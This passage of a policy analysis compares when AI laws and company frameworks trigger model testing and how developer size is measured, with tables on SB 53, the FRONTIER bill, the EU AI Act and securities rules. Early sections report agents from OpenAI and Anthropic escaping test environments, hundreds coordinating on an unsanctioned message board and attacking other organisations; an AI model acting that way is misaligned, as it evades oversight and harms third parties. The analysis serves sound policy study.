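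The harm happened during OpenAI's evaluation, so a rule that requires testing before internal use seems to apply too late. Even California's vetoed SB 1047 exempted training and evaluation from its assessment duty, and that exemption would have covered an evaluation like OpenAI's. Before a developer first tests a model with tools, it should have to show, through tests without network access, that its test environment can contain the model.

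The attack also shows why a test's description should state how many copies of the model ran at once. An evaluator who ran one agent at a time could not have seen hundreds of them coordinating. The incident is weak evidence about when to test, because it is one case at one company and an earlier test of a single agent might have found nothing unusual.

### Capability in the EU AI Act

Under Article 51 of the AI Act, technical tools such as benchmarks can show that a model has high-impact capabilities. A model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have them, so the European Commission does not have to prove this for each large model. The Commission can also designate a smaller model if it finds equivalent capabilities or impact, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office.

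Besides parameters, data and compute, the criteria in Annex XIII include the kinds of input and output the model handles and its results on benchmarks and other evaluations. These evaluations can cover the model's autonomy, its ability to learn new tasks and the tools it has access to. The remaining criteria, which concern reach, are the model's impact on the EU market and its number of registered end-users. The impact is presumed to be high once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model.

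The Commission can assess the first three criteria before or during training, but it can know the evaluation results only once a version of the model exists, and the user numbers only after release. Designation therefore works best as a late correction for models that prove more capable, or more widely used, than expected from their compute. The annex sets no date for the evaluation results, and it mentions tools but not run-time compute. A provider whose model reaches the benchmark level only with a very large amount of run-time compute could dispute whether the capability belongs to the model.

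Designation is more stable than a test score, and a model can't lose it because of one disappointing result. The provider must wait six months after the decision before asking for a reassessment, and the request must give new, detailed and objective reasons. If the Commission keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again.

Once a model has the status, Article 55 requires its provider to evaluate it, and a recital adds that this should happen in particular before the model first reaches the market. Providers that sign the EU's 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, as a way of showing compliance, must carry out a full risk assessment at least before placing the model on the market. Throughout the model's life, they must also run lighter tests, which can be automated, at trigger points they choose and justify. The Code suggests defining these points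 by time, training compute, stage of development, user access, run-time compute or the model's tools.

A signatory sends the AI Office a report on the model, and must update it when there are reasonable grounds to believe that the case for the model's safety no longer holds. The Code's examples of such grounds include a material change in capability through further training, new tools or more run-time compute. A signatory must also send an update at least every six months for the most capable models it has on the market, with exceptions such as when a model hasn't changed.

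Of the legal instruments compared here, the Code comes closest to covering all four dates. Its weakness is that signatories choose their own trigger points for the lighter tests. One provider might test after every tenth of a training run and another only at the end, and both could argue their choice was appropriate.

### New and substantially modified models

SB 53, the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), requires frontier developers to publish a transparency report by the time they deploy a new or substantially modified frontier model. Only large frontier developers must include summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments in the report. Because the duty concerns publication, it sets a latest date for the assessment but no earliest one. A developer could test a version in March, train it further until May and publish the March result in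 June, but it would have to argue that the later training made no important difference.

The federal bill has the same trigger, but its definition of a substantial modification depends on how the developer deploys the model. As the table shows, this causes even more trouble for retesting than for counting compute. The California column is uncertain because SB 53 doesn't define a substantial modification.

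| Change to a released model | SB 53: "substantially modified version" | FRONTIER bill, read literally | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| More reinforcement learning, same product | Probably, if the change is large | No, unless the result counts as "new" | Update if capability changes materially |
| New tools, same weights | Unclear | Yes, if the change calls for a risk assessment | Update if capability changes materially |
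| Much longer reasoning, same weights | Unclear | Only if it counts as a change in deployment | Update if capability changes materially |
| Publication of the weights | Unclear | Yes, if the change calls for a risk assessment | Update if use changes materially |

The federal bill's definition rightly accounts for new features, which can make a model more dangerous even when its weights stay the same. A reader of SB 53 might look only for changed weights. But the federal definition is circular, because a change is substantial only if it "necessitates" a risk assessment, and a developer may need to test the model to find out whether an assessment is necessary.

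Each large developer's framework would have to describe how it decides when to test, although the Under Secretary of Commerce would write criteria too. Those criteria could limit the developer's discretion and remove the circularity by requiring a short, fixed set of tests after any significant change to the weights, tools or run-time limits. If the results changed by more than a stated amount, the developer would have to do a full assessment.

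For the largest companies, the bill also requires regular reviews that don't depend on modifications. A very large frontier developer must retain a licensed independent verification organisation, which assesses its safety framework and how it monitors and reduces risk, including the risk from internal use. The organisation decides how often to report, but must do so at least every six months. These reviews would catch gradual changes, such as a dozen small updates that were each too minor to count. They mainly cover the developer's controls, though, and the bill leaves the organisation to propose its own benchmarks and methods in its licence application.

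### A classified threshold

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, is based on capability and has no compute threshold. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring AI models' cyber abilities and determining the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA makes "such a determination" after consulting other officials.

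The wording leaves some doubt about whether the director determines the general threshold or the designation of a particular model. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, takes it to mean that the director decides whether each model crosses the threshold. That is probably how it works in practice, because a separate clause lets developers ask the government whether a model meets the designation.

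Developers can ask while the model is still under development, so testing under the order can start before deployment. They can then give the government access for up to 30 days before they plan to release the model to other trusted partners. The order sets no minimum. In an example from Erben and colleagues, a regulator needs four weeks to set up its evaluations, which would leave at most two days to run them. The arrangement is voluntary, and the order rules out using it to create a licensing requirement.

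Hickok accepts that secrecy stops adversaries from working out which exploits the government can detect. But she objects that smaller companies, researchers and the public can't know where the threshold is or whether officials apply it consistently, and that without security clearance, even a model's own developers may not know. As long as participation is voluntary, a developer that guesses wrong loses little. A secret threshold would be unacceptable for a legal duty with penalties, because a company couldn't find out in advance whether it had to comply. The government could publish the threshold in general terms, with examples of models on each side, and keep only the test questions secret.

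### When companies retest

The first company frameworks tied new tests to effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms and data. If a new method gets the same performance from half the operations, a model trained with it has twice the effective compute. If a company's effective compute grows by a factor of g each year, a rule that requires a test after every m-fold increase produces one about every

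12 × ln(m) / ln(g) months

The table assumes, hypothetically, that effective compute grows twelvefold a year.

| Early framework | Increase that triggered a test | Interval at twelvefold growth |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, December 2023 | 2 times | 3.3 months |
| Anthropic, September 2023 | 4 times | 6.7 months |
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | 6 times | 8.7 months |

Anthropic also tested every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and tools, and Google DeepMind planned tests after every three months of fine-tuning progress. These extra tests were necessary because effective compute measures training and misses improvements in how people use a finished model.

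The companies have since moved to triggers based on releases and judgements about capability. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, relies on risk reports that cover the company's models together and appear every three to six months. When Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it must explain how the model changes the analysis.

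The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers every frontier model the company plans to release. It also covers agents used only inside the company if they substantially advance the state of the art, and deployment changes, such as enabling fine-tuning, that make an earlier assessment inapplicable. An incremental update needs a new assessment only if its capability rises unexpectedly. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules after the Hugging Face attack.

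The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework calls for a risk assessment before a new frontier model is first deployed externally. Later versions of the model need another assessment if they have meaningful new capabilities or perform materially better. For some risks, including those from models that could speed up AI research, the company also reviews large internal deployments.

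These triggers track risk better than a multiple of compute does, because they can respond to a new tool or an unexpected jump in ability. But an outsider can't easily check whether a company was right to call an improvement immaterial, whereas they could at least roughly check whether effective compute had grown fourfold. Regular dates partly solve this problem, and Anthropic's three-to-six-month cycle is the easiest of the new triggers for an outsider to verify.

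### Models below the American threshold

In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models the company had released that year used less than 10^26 FLOP. If he is right, several of the most capable models in the world may not be frontier models under the American laws. He gave no totals for individual models and didn't say how Anthropic had counted, such as whether it had included synthetic data. One or more of the models may also have exceeded the threshold. A single such model would keep Anthropic a frontier developer in California, but duties specific to frontier models, such as publishing a transparency report, would not apply to the models below the threshold.

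The statement is about Claude, so it doesn't show how much compute OpenAI used to train the models that attacked Hugging Face. It is more relevant to Anthropic's own incidents. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that agents from both companies escaped from tests and attacked other organisations. Without compute totals for each model, nobody outside Anthropic can tell which of its incidents involved a frontier model.

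McCandlish also said that, according to California's report *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, the compute threshold had left such incidents outside the law's scope. The state's Government Operations Agency wrote the report, dated 16 November 2026, with advice from four outside experts. The two public summaries don't support his claim, since the Governor of California's press release, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), doesn't mention the compute threshold, and neither does CalMatters' list of the report's recommendations.

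Another explanation for the gap is that SB 53, as CalMatters describes it, requires companies to report only incidents that involve death, injury or the "materialization of a catastrophic risk", which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. The summer's attacks appear to have caused none of these harms, so this part of the law would not have required a developer to report them even if the model had used ten times the threshold compute.

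CalMatters' summary leaves out the act's category for dangerous deception of the developer, which applies outside tests designed to elicit that behaviour. Hundreds of supposedly isolated agents communicating on an unsanctioned message board could arguably qualify, since a test of hacking ability isn't designed to elicit deception. But this category, too, covers only frontier models. The compute threshold and the harm requirement can each exclude an incident, so lowering only one could still leave incidents out. The federal bill would remove the harm requirement for loss of control but keep the compute threshold.

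California's legislators acknowledged in SB 53's findings that models behind the frontier, or from smaller companies, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that further legislation may then be necessary. McCandlish's statement, if accurate, suggests that a test based on compute alone already misses some highly capable models, which is relevant to any proposal to change the compute threshold.

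The November report's proposals would add test dates. The Governor of California recommends mandatory independent safety testing throughout training, development and deployment. Wiblin writes in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that companies would also have to report any loss of control, even if no one was hurt. According to CalMatters, the proposed deadline for reporting critical incidents is 48 hours, down from 15 days. None of these proposals is law yet.

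The report also proposes regulating run-time compute. Companies would report each quarter how they divide their computing power, including the share that AI systems use to do AI research, and the state could cap that share. A cap would cover internal use that rules tied to a model's release date would miss. It would also apply to a company whose models were all trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, unless the legislature limited the rules to developers above the training threshold. As Wiblin points out, the law would have to define AI research so that companies couldn't avoid the cap by relabelling the work.

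### Cost, reliability and legal certainty

Testing a model at every stage mainly takes skilled people and time. Automated tests use little compute compared with training, but experts have to write realistic tasks, build safe environments and judge answers that a computer can't mark. If a finished model has to wait a month for them, the developer earns nothing from it during that time. Wiblin, who supports California's plan, concedes that there aren't yet enough qualified independent evaluators to audit every company in depth. A law that required a full outside assessment of every saved version would use up their time on models that nobody was about to use.

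More tests also mean more false alarms. If a short automated test wrongly flags a safe model 5% of the time, and the errors are independent, ten tests during a training run have a 40% chance of raising at least one false alarm. A single positive result should therefore lead to a fuller test within a few days, with limits on the model's access in the meantime, but it shouldn't by itself change the model's legal status. Missing a danger is worse than a false alarm, and more tests of the same kind won't necessarily find what the first one missed, because all the tests may lack the same tool or use too little run-time compute.

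Test results are also more reliable when evaluators are independent. CalMatters notes that *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) had already called for outside evaluations. But outside evaluators depend on the companies for access and often for income. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the labs. The November report suggests that the state consider assigning evaluators itself.

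Lawmakers also have to decide who bears the risk of an uncertain result. Under California's plan, companies would have to prove that they comply, and a court could make that proof a condition of further development. Requiring proof is reasonable if the company has to show that it ran specified tests and met specified standards. But a company could never fully prove that a model lacks a dangerous ability, because a model could fail a test a hundred times in a row and still have a success rate of 3%.

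A law can use compute, perhaps with a threshold lower than 10^26 operations, to decide which models must be tested, and then use the results to decide how strictly the developer must secure the model and limit access to it. The strongest argument against using test results to decide who is covered is that companies need legal certainty. A company can't know its results in advance, and a better scaffold may change them a week later. This is much less of a problem if the company already knows that it must test. The law would still allow models below the compute threshold to be designated based on their capabilities.

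A workable schedule would start with short automated tests at fixed fractions of planned training compute. The developer would run a fuller assessment before staff use the model with access to the company's systems, and another, with outside evaluators, before deployment. After deployment, it would repeat the short tests every six months and after any significant change to the weights, tools or run-time limits. Each assessment would be valid only for the set-up it describes, so a developer that cleared a model for 50,000 tokens of reasoning per task would need a new test before allowing five million.

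## On what date is a developer's size measured?

A company that has trained a frontier model owes the heaviest American duties only if it is also large. California, New York and Illinois measure size once a year, using revenue from the preceding calendar year. The federal FRONTIER bill would measure it on the first day of every month, using revenue and AI spending over the preceding 36 months. A fast-growing developer can therefore become large under the federal test many months before it does in California. A developer that spends billions but sells nothing may never be large under either test.

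### Why the laws add a financial test

California's SB 53 requires every frontier developer to report critical safety incidents and publish a short transparency report with basic facts such as a model's release date, languages and intended uses. Large frontier developers must also publish a safety framework, summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, report to the state on internal use and give staff an anonymous channel for safety concerns.

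California's stated reason for the distinction, in the act's findings, is "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". The $500 million revenue threshold looks more like a compromise than an estimate of where risk begins. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for legislators by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists the changes that narrowed the bill to meet its opponents' concerns. One raised the threshold from $100 million to $500 million. Another removed the Attorney General's power to adjust by regulation which developers the act covers, leaving the Department of Technology to make recommendations each year.

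Similarly, Representative Scott Franklin, a cosponsor of the federal bill, says in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) that "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way" and that the bill focuses on a handful of companies.

The financial test will probably matter more over time. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* cites a projection of about 30 models above 10^26 operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Many of those models will come from the same few companies, but if the projection is even roughly right, the compute threshold will exclude fewer and fewer developers, and the financial test will be the main thing limiting the strict duties to a small group.

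### Regulating the company or the model

Some of these duties have little to do with any single model. A company has one security team, one set of managers and one process for handling staff complaints, and it may use several models together to build the next one. This is the main argument for developer-based regulation, which regulates a company because of its size or activities instead of assessing each model separately. A regulator could require the company to manage the risks of all its work, including unreleased models and models trained with less compute than the threshold. Most of Anthropic's 2026 releases are below the threshold if Sam McCandlish is right.

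Developer-based rules may also be easier to administer, because a company's size changes more slowly than its list of models and outsiders can often check it, at least for listed companies.

The main objection to a company-size test is that size is a poor measure of danger, as California's legislators partly conceded in SB 53's findings. Training costs fall as chips and methods improve, so a company with 50 employees could eventually build a model that only the largest companies can build today, and the test would not cover it. The test can also cover too much, because a retailer with $50 billion in revenue counts as large from the first day of its first AI project.

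Under the American state laws and the federal bill, who has the heavier duties depends on the developer, and what most of those duties cover depends on the model. A company's size matters only if it has a frontier model, which excludes ordinary retailers. The required framework applies to the developer's frontier models, so even a very large company need not cover a model below the compute threshold. In the EU, systemic-risk status belongs to the model, and the 10^25 FLOP presumption applies whatever the provider's revenue.

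*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, includes the choice of which companies to cover among the early decisions that will shape how California manages AI risk for years. It describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later policy by trusting companies to design their own risk management while giving government the power to verify their claims. If the aim is to gather evidence, revenue is an odd way to choose which companies supply it, because a laboratory with no customers may know more about the risks of advanced models than a company that sells a less advanced one to millions of people.

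### The calendar-year test

SB 53 defines a large frontier developer as one that, together with its affiliates, had annual gross revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. New York's amended act has the same revenue test, and so does the Illinois law, as National Law Review reports. The definition doesn't set a date for determining a developer's status, but "the preceding calendar year" changes each 1 January, so in practice that is when a company's revenue can change its status.

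The test covers all revenue, not only revenue from AI. SB 53 doesn't define gross revenue, and it uses the calendar year even for companies with a different financial year. A company that closes its books on 30 June would have to add two half-years together, because its audited annual accounts wouldn't show the calendar-year figure. Even a company that uses the calendar year won't have final figures on 1 January. A company expecting about $500 million should prepare as if it will cross the threshold, because the status begins before the final figures are ready.

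An annual test is slow to catch fast-growing companies. Suppose a developer's monthly revenue is $10 million in January 2028 and then grows by 15% each month.

| Period | Revenue | Status in California during the period |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | $290 million | Not large |
| December 2028, annualised | $558 million | Not large |
| 2029 | $1.55 billion | Not large |
| December 2029, annualised | $3.0 billion | Not large |
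| From 1 January 2030 | | Large |

Throughout 2029, the company is below California's $500 million threshold because the law counts only what it earned in 2028, which was $290 million. When it becomes large on 1 January 2030, it is earning at a rate of about $3 billion a year. If California instead checked earnings over the most recent 12 months, and did so monthly, the company would become large on 1 May 2029, eight months earlier.

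The delay helps companies by letting them know in advance that the status will apply to them. This developer's 2029 revenue passes $500 million during July, so it has more than five months to write a framework.

### The monthly look-back

The bill in the U.S. House of Representatives adds up each company's revenue and AI-related development spending over the 36 months before the first day of each calendar month. A large frontier developer has revenue above $50 million and spending of at least $1 billion over that period, and a very large one has revenue above $5 billion and spending of at least $10 billion. The lower revenue threshold averages less than $17 million a year, so the spending test will determine whether most developers count as large.

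If x(m) is the amount spent in month m, and S(m) is the total on the first day of that month, then

S(m) = x(m−1) + x(m−2) + … + x(m−36)

and the total changes from one month to the next by

S(m+1) − S(m) = x(m) − x(m−36)

The company therefore adds its spending from the month that has just ended and drops its spending from the same month three years earlier. Suppose the total is $970 million on 1 May 2028. The company spends $55 million in May and drops the $5 million it spent in May 2025. On 1 June the total is $1.02 billion, and the company has met the spending test.

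A long window smooths out the large, irregular costs of training. With a one-year window, a company that spends heavily on a model every second year could repeatedly qualify and drop out. Measuring size monthly keeps the delay short, since a company that passes $1 billion on 10 May waits only until 1 June.

The bill's definition of spending doesn't make it entirely clear which month an expense belongs to. It covers amounts "paid or incurred" for developing, training, modifying, securing or evaluating AI. If a supplier delivers a $40 million computing service in May and the company pays for it in June, the expense could count in either month, but not both. Counting it in June could delay the status by a month. The earlier date would be harder to manipulate, because a company can postpone a payment more easily than the work. The bill also doesn't specify how to divide the cost of chips used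 partly for training and partly for serving customers. A company with a $1.5 billion data centre would count $900 million if it assigned 60% of the cost to development, and $1.05 billion if it assigned 70%.

A company can also meet the financial tests before it becomes a frontier developer. Suppose a company has met both tests for years and first becomes a frontier developer on 10 June, whichever reading of "initiated the training" applies. The monthly date seems to govern only the financial totals, and the company met those tests on 1 June, so it probably becomes a large frontier developer on 10 June. If its whole status were determined only at the next monthly check, it would become large on 1 July, and every deadline would fall three weeks later.

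### Ninety days to comply

Under the federal bill, a company has 90 days from when it "first qualifies" as a large frontier developer to publish a safety framework, hire an outside auditor and file a disclosure statement with the Commerce Department. None of these deadlines can fall earlier than a year after enactment. A very large frontier developer also has 90 days to hire an independent verification organisation, or a year from when the government first licenses one with room for a new client, whichever is later.

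These grace periods give a company time to finish its accounts as well as its framework. A developer that qualifies on 1 June won't know its final May spending until later in the month, but will still have more than two months left. If it mistakenly thought it had qualified on 1 July and published its framework on 29 September, it would be 30 days late. The bill allows a penalty of up to $1 million per violation and counts each day separately, so the maximum would be about $30 million. A court would presumably impose much less for an honest accounting mistake.

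Some federal duties have no 90-day grace period of their own, including the duty to send the government a summary of risks from internal use at least every three months. If a company qualifies on 1 June, its first summary would be due around 1 September, at almost the same time as the framework.

Illinois applies its 90-day period more narrowly. According to National Law Review, a large frontier developer must hire an auditor from 1 January 2028 or within 90 days of becoming large. The registration requirement begins on 1 January 2027 and the framework requirement on 1 January 2028, but the account mentions no 90-day period for either. An unregistered developer faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, compared with $10,000 a day under the federal bill.

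SB 53 has no grace period for newly large developers. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) notes that the act took effect on 1 January 2026, so its general start date doesn't give them extra time either. A company's only warning is its own revenue, and the time it has to prepare varies. A company whose revenue for the year passes $500 million in March has nine months, while one that passes it on 20 December has 12 days. California could fix this by copying the federal 90-day grace period, which would reduce safety only slightly because the annual test already causes much longer delays.

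### The same developer under both tests

Suppose a frontier developer earns $400 million in 2027 and $2 billion in 2028, and its 36-month spending first reaches $1 billion on the 1 June 2028 status date. Suppose also that Congress enacted the federal bill in its current form more than a year before that date.

| | California (SB 53) | Illinois | FRONTIER bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period measured | Calendar year 2028 | Calendar year 2028 | 1 June 2025 to 31 May 2028 |
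| Becomes large | 1 January 2029 | 1 January 2029 | 1 June 2028 |
| Framework due | 1 January 2029 | 1 January 2029 | 30 August 2028 |
| Outside auditor hired by | No requirement | 1 April 2029 | 30 August 2028 |
| Next date on which the size test could change its status | 1 January 2030 | 1 January 2030 | 1 July 2028 |

New York's revenue test also makes the company large on 1 January 2029. The company gains the federal status seven months before the state one, but the grace period cuts the gap between the framework deadlines to four months.

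The gap matters if the company releases a new frontier model in October 2028. In California, its transparency report needs only basic facts about the model. Under the federal bill, the company already has a framework, and its report must include the risk assessments it made under it. The model's users and the company's ability to pay for a risk assessment are the same in either case.

A developer sometimes meets California's test first. If this developer had spent only $700 million over three years, it would still have become large in California on 1 January 2029 but wouldn't have met the federal test at all. The bill's general start date can also make the federal framework due after California's. If Congress had enacted the bill on 1 March 2028, the federal framework would have been due on 1 March 2029, two months after California's.

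Companies might not face both tests at once. Representative Lori Trahan's office says the federal legislation would bring the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws under federal control, as Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. In September 2026 the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, hoped for a committee hearing in November and a full House vote as early as December. If the bill replaced the state tests, the fast-growing company above would face strict duties sooner, while a company with high revenue but low spending might avoid them.

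### Falling below the threshold

Neither SB 53's definition nor the federal one has a separate exit rule. Both are based on a company's finances over a moving period, so a company stops meeting the definition when its totals fall far enough. If the developer in the example earned $450 million in 2029, it would no longer count as a large developer in California on 1 January 2030. It would still be a frontier developer and keep the lighter duties, because it "has trained" a frontier model.

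A company can lose the federal status without any recent change in its business. Suppose a company spends $25 million a month on AI development, or $900 million over 36 months, and also made a single payment of $150 million in March 2027. Its total is $1.05 billion while that payment is in the window. The window still includes March 2027 on 1 March 2030, but not on 1 April, when the total falls to $900 million. The company then stops being a large frontier developer, even though it has the same staff, the same monthly budget and perhaps the same model on sale.

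Companies near the threshold could also cross it more than once. Because the bill gives 90 days from when a developer "first qualifies", a company that returns probably gets no new grace period. A developer that qualified on 1 June, dropped out on 1 August and returned on 1 September would owe a framework immediately, although it had been large for only two months. That seems fair to a company that has already published one, but harder on a company that stopped writing its framework in August because it thought it no longer needed one.

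Legislators seem to have thought more about when the heavy duties begin than about when they end. The federal bill requires "a large frontier developer" to keep each audit report for as long as one of its frontier models is deployed, plus five years, but a company that has shrunk could argue that it is no longer a large frontier developer. Security duties have the same problem. Losing a model's weights is just as dangerous after the developer's revenue halves, so the developer should at least have to keep protecting the models it trained while it was large.

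### Mergers and new affiliates

SB 53 and the federal bill both count affiliates' finances, but neither specifies whether revenue an affiliate earned before joining the group counts if it joined during or after the measurement period. Suppose a conglomerate with $20 billion in revenue and $2 billion in AI spending buys a small frontier developer on 15 March 2029. The developer earned $40 million in 2028 and spent $600 million on AI over three years.

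SB 53 refers to the revenue that a developer "together with its affiliates" had in the preceding year. The most natural reading is that this includes everything its current affiliates earned last year. On that reading, the developer becomes large on the day of the purchase and needs a framework at once. A company could instead argue that revenue counts only if it was earned while the two were affiliated. The developer would then become large on 1 January 2030, since the conglomerate would earn far more than $500 million in the rest of 2029.

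Under the natural reading of the federal bill, the developer becomes large on 1 April 2029, the first monthly status date after the purchase, and its framework is due on 30 June. This arrangement suits a merger better, because the new owner may not learn how the developer manages risk until after the deal closes. If the deal closed on 2 April instead, the status would begin on 1 May.

The federal bill's definition of "affiliate" describes only control through an intermediary, while California's SB 53 covers control exercised "directly or indirectly". Read literally, the federal definition would include a developer that a conglomerate owns through a holding company but not one that it owns directly. A court might correct this, but Congress would do better to copy California's wording. Neither text defines control. An investor with 30% of the votes usually doesn't control a company, but it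 may if it can also appoint most of the board.

Selling a developer's assets raises the opposite problem. A newly formed company could buy a frontier model, hire the engineers who built it and continue their work. It would have no history of revenue or spending and wouldn't have trained a frontier model itself, so it might have none of these duties until it started a large training run of its own. Other parts of the federal bill already address such sales. An emergency order restricting a dangerous model would bind the developer's "successors and assigns", and a large developer must renew its disclosure statement by the date it transfers ownership of a frontier model. The size test should likewise count the seller's past training, revenue and spending as the buyer's when the buyer takes over the business.

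### Well-funded developers with little revenue

A developer's revenue can be very different from the amount it can spend. Investors may finance a developer for years before it sells anything, and a company may keep its best model for internal research instead of selling it. The table applies the two tests to five hypothetical frontier developers on 1 January 2029.

| Developer | Revenue in 2028 | Revenue over 36 months | AI spending over 36 months | California | FRONTIER bill |
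|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory with no product | None | None | $4 billion | Not large | Not large |
| Young company with a first product | $60 million | $80 million | $1.5 billion | Not large | Large |
| Frugal developer | $700 million | $1.1 billion | $600 million | Large | Not large |
| Retailer with one frontier model | $50 billion | $140 billion | $400 million | Large | Not large |
| Leading AI company | $9 billion | $14 billion | $30 billion | Large | Very large |

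The result for the young company under California's SB 53 is hard to reconcile with the act's purpose. The act directs the Department of Technology to recommend updates so that "large frontier developer" applies to "well-resourced frontier developers". A company that can spend $1.5 billion in three years is well resourced in the ordinary sense. The department could recommend adding a spending test, which would be consistent with that purpose.

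A laboratory with no product meets neither test, because the federal bill requires revenue as well as spending. It would still have to report critical safety incidents, but it would not need a framework, an audit or regular summaries of risks from internal use, even though internal use may be its entire business. If it never deploys the model, it also doesn't have to publish a transparency report.

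Even the laboratory's lack of revenue could be disputed. If it keeps $3 billion of investors' money in the bank at 4% interest, it earns $120 million a year, far more than the bill's threshold of $50 million for three years. Companies usually report this interest separately from revenue, but the bill doesn't define "gross revenues", and a regulator could argue that the term includes interest. A laboratory's duty to write a safety framework shouldn't depend on how it classifies its bank interest.

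Congress could solve this by dropping the $50 million revenue test and making $1 billion of spending sufficient for the lower tier. Revenue is easier to verify than spending, because auditors already check it and listed companies publish it. This is the main argument for keeping a revenue test, but it supports California's test, which uses revenue alone, better than the federal one, under which the government has to verify spending anyway. The $50 million test doesn't usefully protect small companies either, because a developer that has spent $1 billion on AI can afford to write down how it manages the risks.

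## How do statutes outside AI fix status on a date?

California's SB 53 and the federal FRONTIER bill have no separate exit rule, so a developer near a financial threshold could gain and lose its status several times. Securities regulators faced the same problem with share prices more than twenty years ago. Legislators and regulators in other fields have had to choose when to count a website's users, an employer's staff or a factory's emissions. They have used five main designs: a check on one date, an average or repeated period, a count over weeks, a status that depends on a single event, and a status that never ends.

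The table compares six rules that use these designs. The last is a policy that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) adopted in 1995 and later withdrew.

| Rule | Status date | Look-back period | Grace period | Exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US securities filer status | Last day of the financial year | Share value on one day, six months earlier | None after the status date | Share value below a lower line at a later year-end check |
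| EU Digital Services Act | Commission's designation | Average of six months | Four months | A full year below the threshold, then four months |
| EU Digital Markets Act | Commission's designation | Three financial years, or one for market value | Six months | Commission review |
| Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act | When the alleged discrimination happens | 20 weeks in this calendar year or the last | None | Two calendar years in a row without 20 qualifying weeks |
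| US diversity jurisdiction | Filing of the lawsuit | None | None | None while the case lasts |
| EPA's 1995 policy | First compliance date of an emission standard | None | Up to three years before that date for existing plants | None |

### A lower line for leaving

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) makes companies report sooner and in more detail once outside investors hold enough of their shares. Under the SEC's *§ 240.12b–2 Definitions* (2024), a company becomes a "large accelerated filer" if those shares are worth at least $700 million, it has been subject to the SEC's reporting rules for at least 12 months, and it has filed an annual report. The company determines its status on the last day of its financial year, using the shares' value on the last business day of its second quarter.

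Suppose a company's outside shares are worth $720 million on 30 June 2027 and $650 million on 31 December. Only the June value counts, so the company becomes a large accelerated filer on 31 December and must file its 2027 annual report within 60 days. The rule has no grace period after that date, but by then the company has known the deciding figure for six months.

The company keeps the status until its outside shares are worth less than $560 million on a later measurement date. That is 80% of the entry threshold, the ratio that National Law Review reports for the SEC's exit thresholds generally. If the shares are worth $650 million in June 2028, the company keeps the status. If they are worth $550 million, it drops to the middle tier, whose thresholds are $75 million for entering and $60 million for leaving.

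The SEC first proposed a much wider gap. Its *Revisions to Accelerated Filer Definition and Accelerated Deadlines for Filing Periodic Reports* (2005) would have let companies leave the top tier promptly only if they fell below $75 million, so a company that had entered at $700 million would have had to lose almost 90% of its value. The present gap is wide enough to absorb ordinary movements in share prices, but it means that two companies of the same size can have different duties. A company that has fallen to $600 million still reports as a large accelerated filer, while one that has risen to $600 million does not.

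*Enhancement of Emerging Growth Company Accommodations and Simplification of Filer Status* (2026), which the SEC proposed in May, would raise the threshold to $2 billion and remove the separate exit threshold. A company's status would change only after its value had been on the other side of the threshold for two consecutive years. The company would calculate its value from its average share price over the last ten trading days of the second quarter, so one volatile day would matter less.

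In the SEC's example, a company below the top tier is worth $1.9 billion in 2025, $2.3 billion in 2026 and $1.9 billion in 2027. It does not become a large accelerated filer, because it is above the threshold in only one year. If it were instead worth $2.5 billion in 2027, it would gain the status at the end of that year and keep it through 2028, even if its value fell back to $1.9 billion. The SEC argues that this is simpler than using two thresholds and gives companies and investors at least a year's warning. It concedes that investors would wait longer for full disclosure from a company that has just grown.

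The proposal would also lengthen the 12-month reporting requirement to 60 months. Georgiev (2026), a law professor at the University of Miami, objects in a comment letter that large businesses would count as new companies after splitting from their parents. His main example is GE Vernova, formerly part of General Electric, whose shares held by outside investors are worth $144 billion. The SEC estimates that the longer wait would reduce the top tier only from 20.7% to 19.2% of reporting companies, but GE Vernova shows that the companies excluded can be very large.

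None of this is law yet. Seyfarth's *Less Is More?* (2026) still described it as a proposal on 5 November, and A&O Shearman's *The SEC’s Public Company Agenda* (2026) reported later that month that the public-company rules the SEC has already proposed should become final in early 2027.

### Averages and repeated years

The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) puts extra duties on online platforms and search engines that average at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. All platforms except those run by small companies must publish their average for the past six months at least twice a year, even if they are far below the threshold. SAP's *Monthly Active Recipients According to the DSA*, for example, reports 221,338 users, about 0.5% of the threshold.

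Under Article 33, reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, the extra duties begin four months after the European Commission notifies the company that it has designated the platform, not when the platform crosses the threshold. The Commission must adopt a decision to designate the platform, after consulting the country where the company is established or considering information from that country's regulator.

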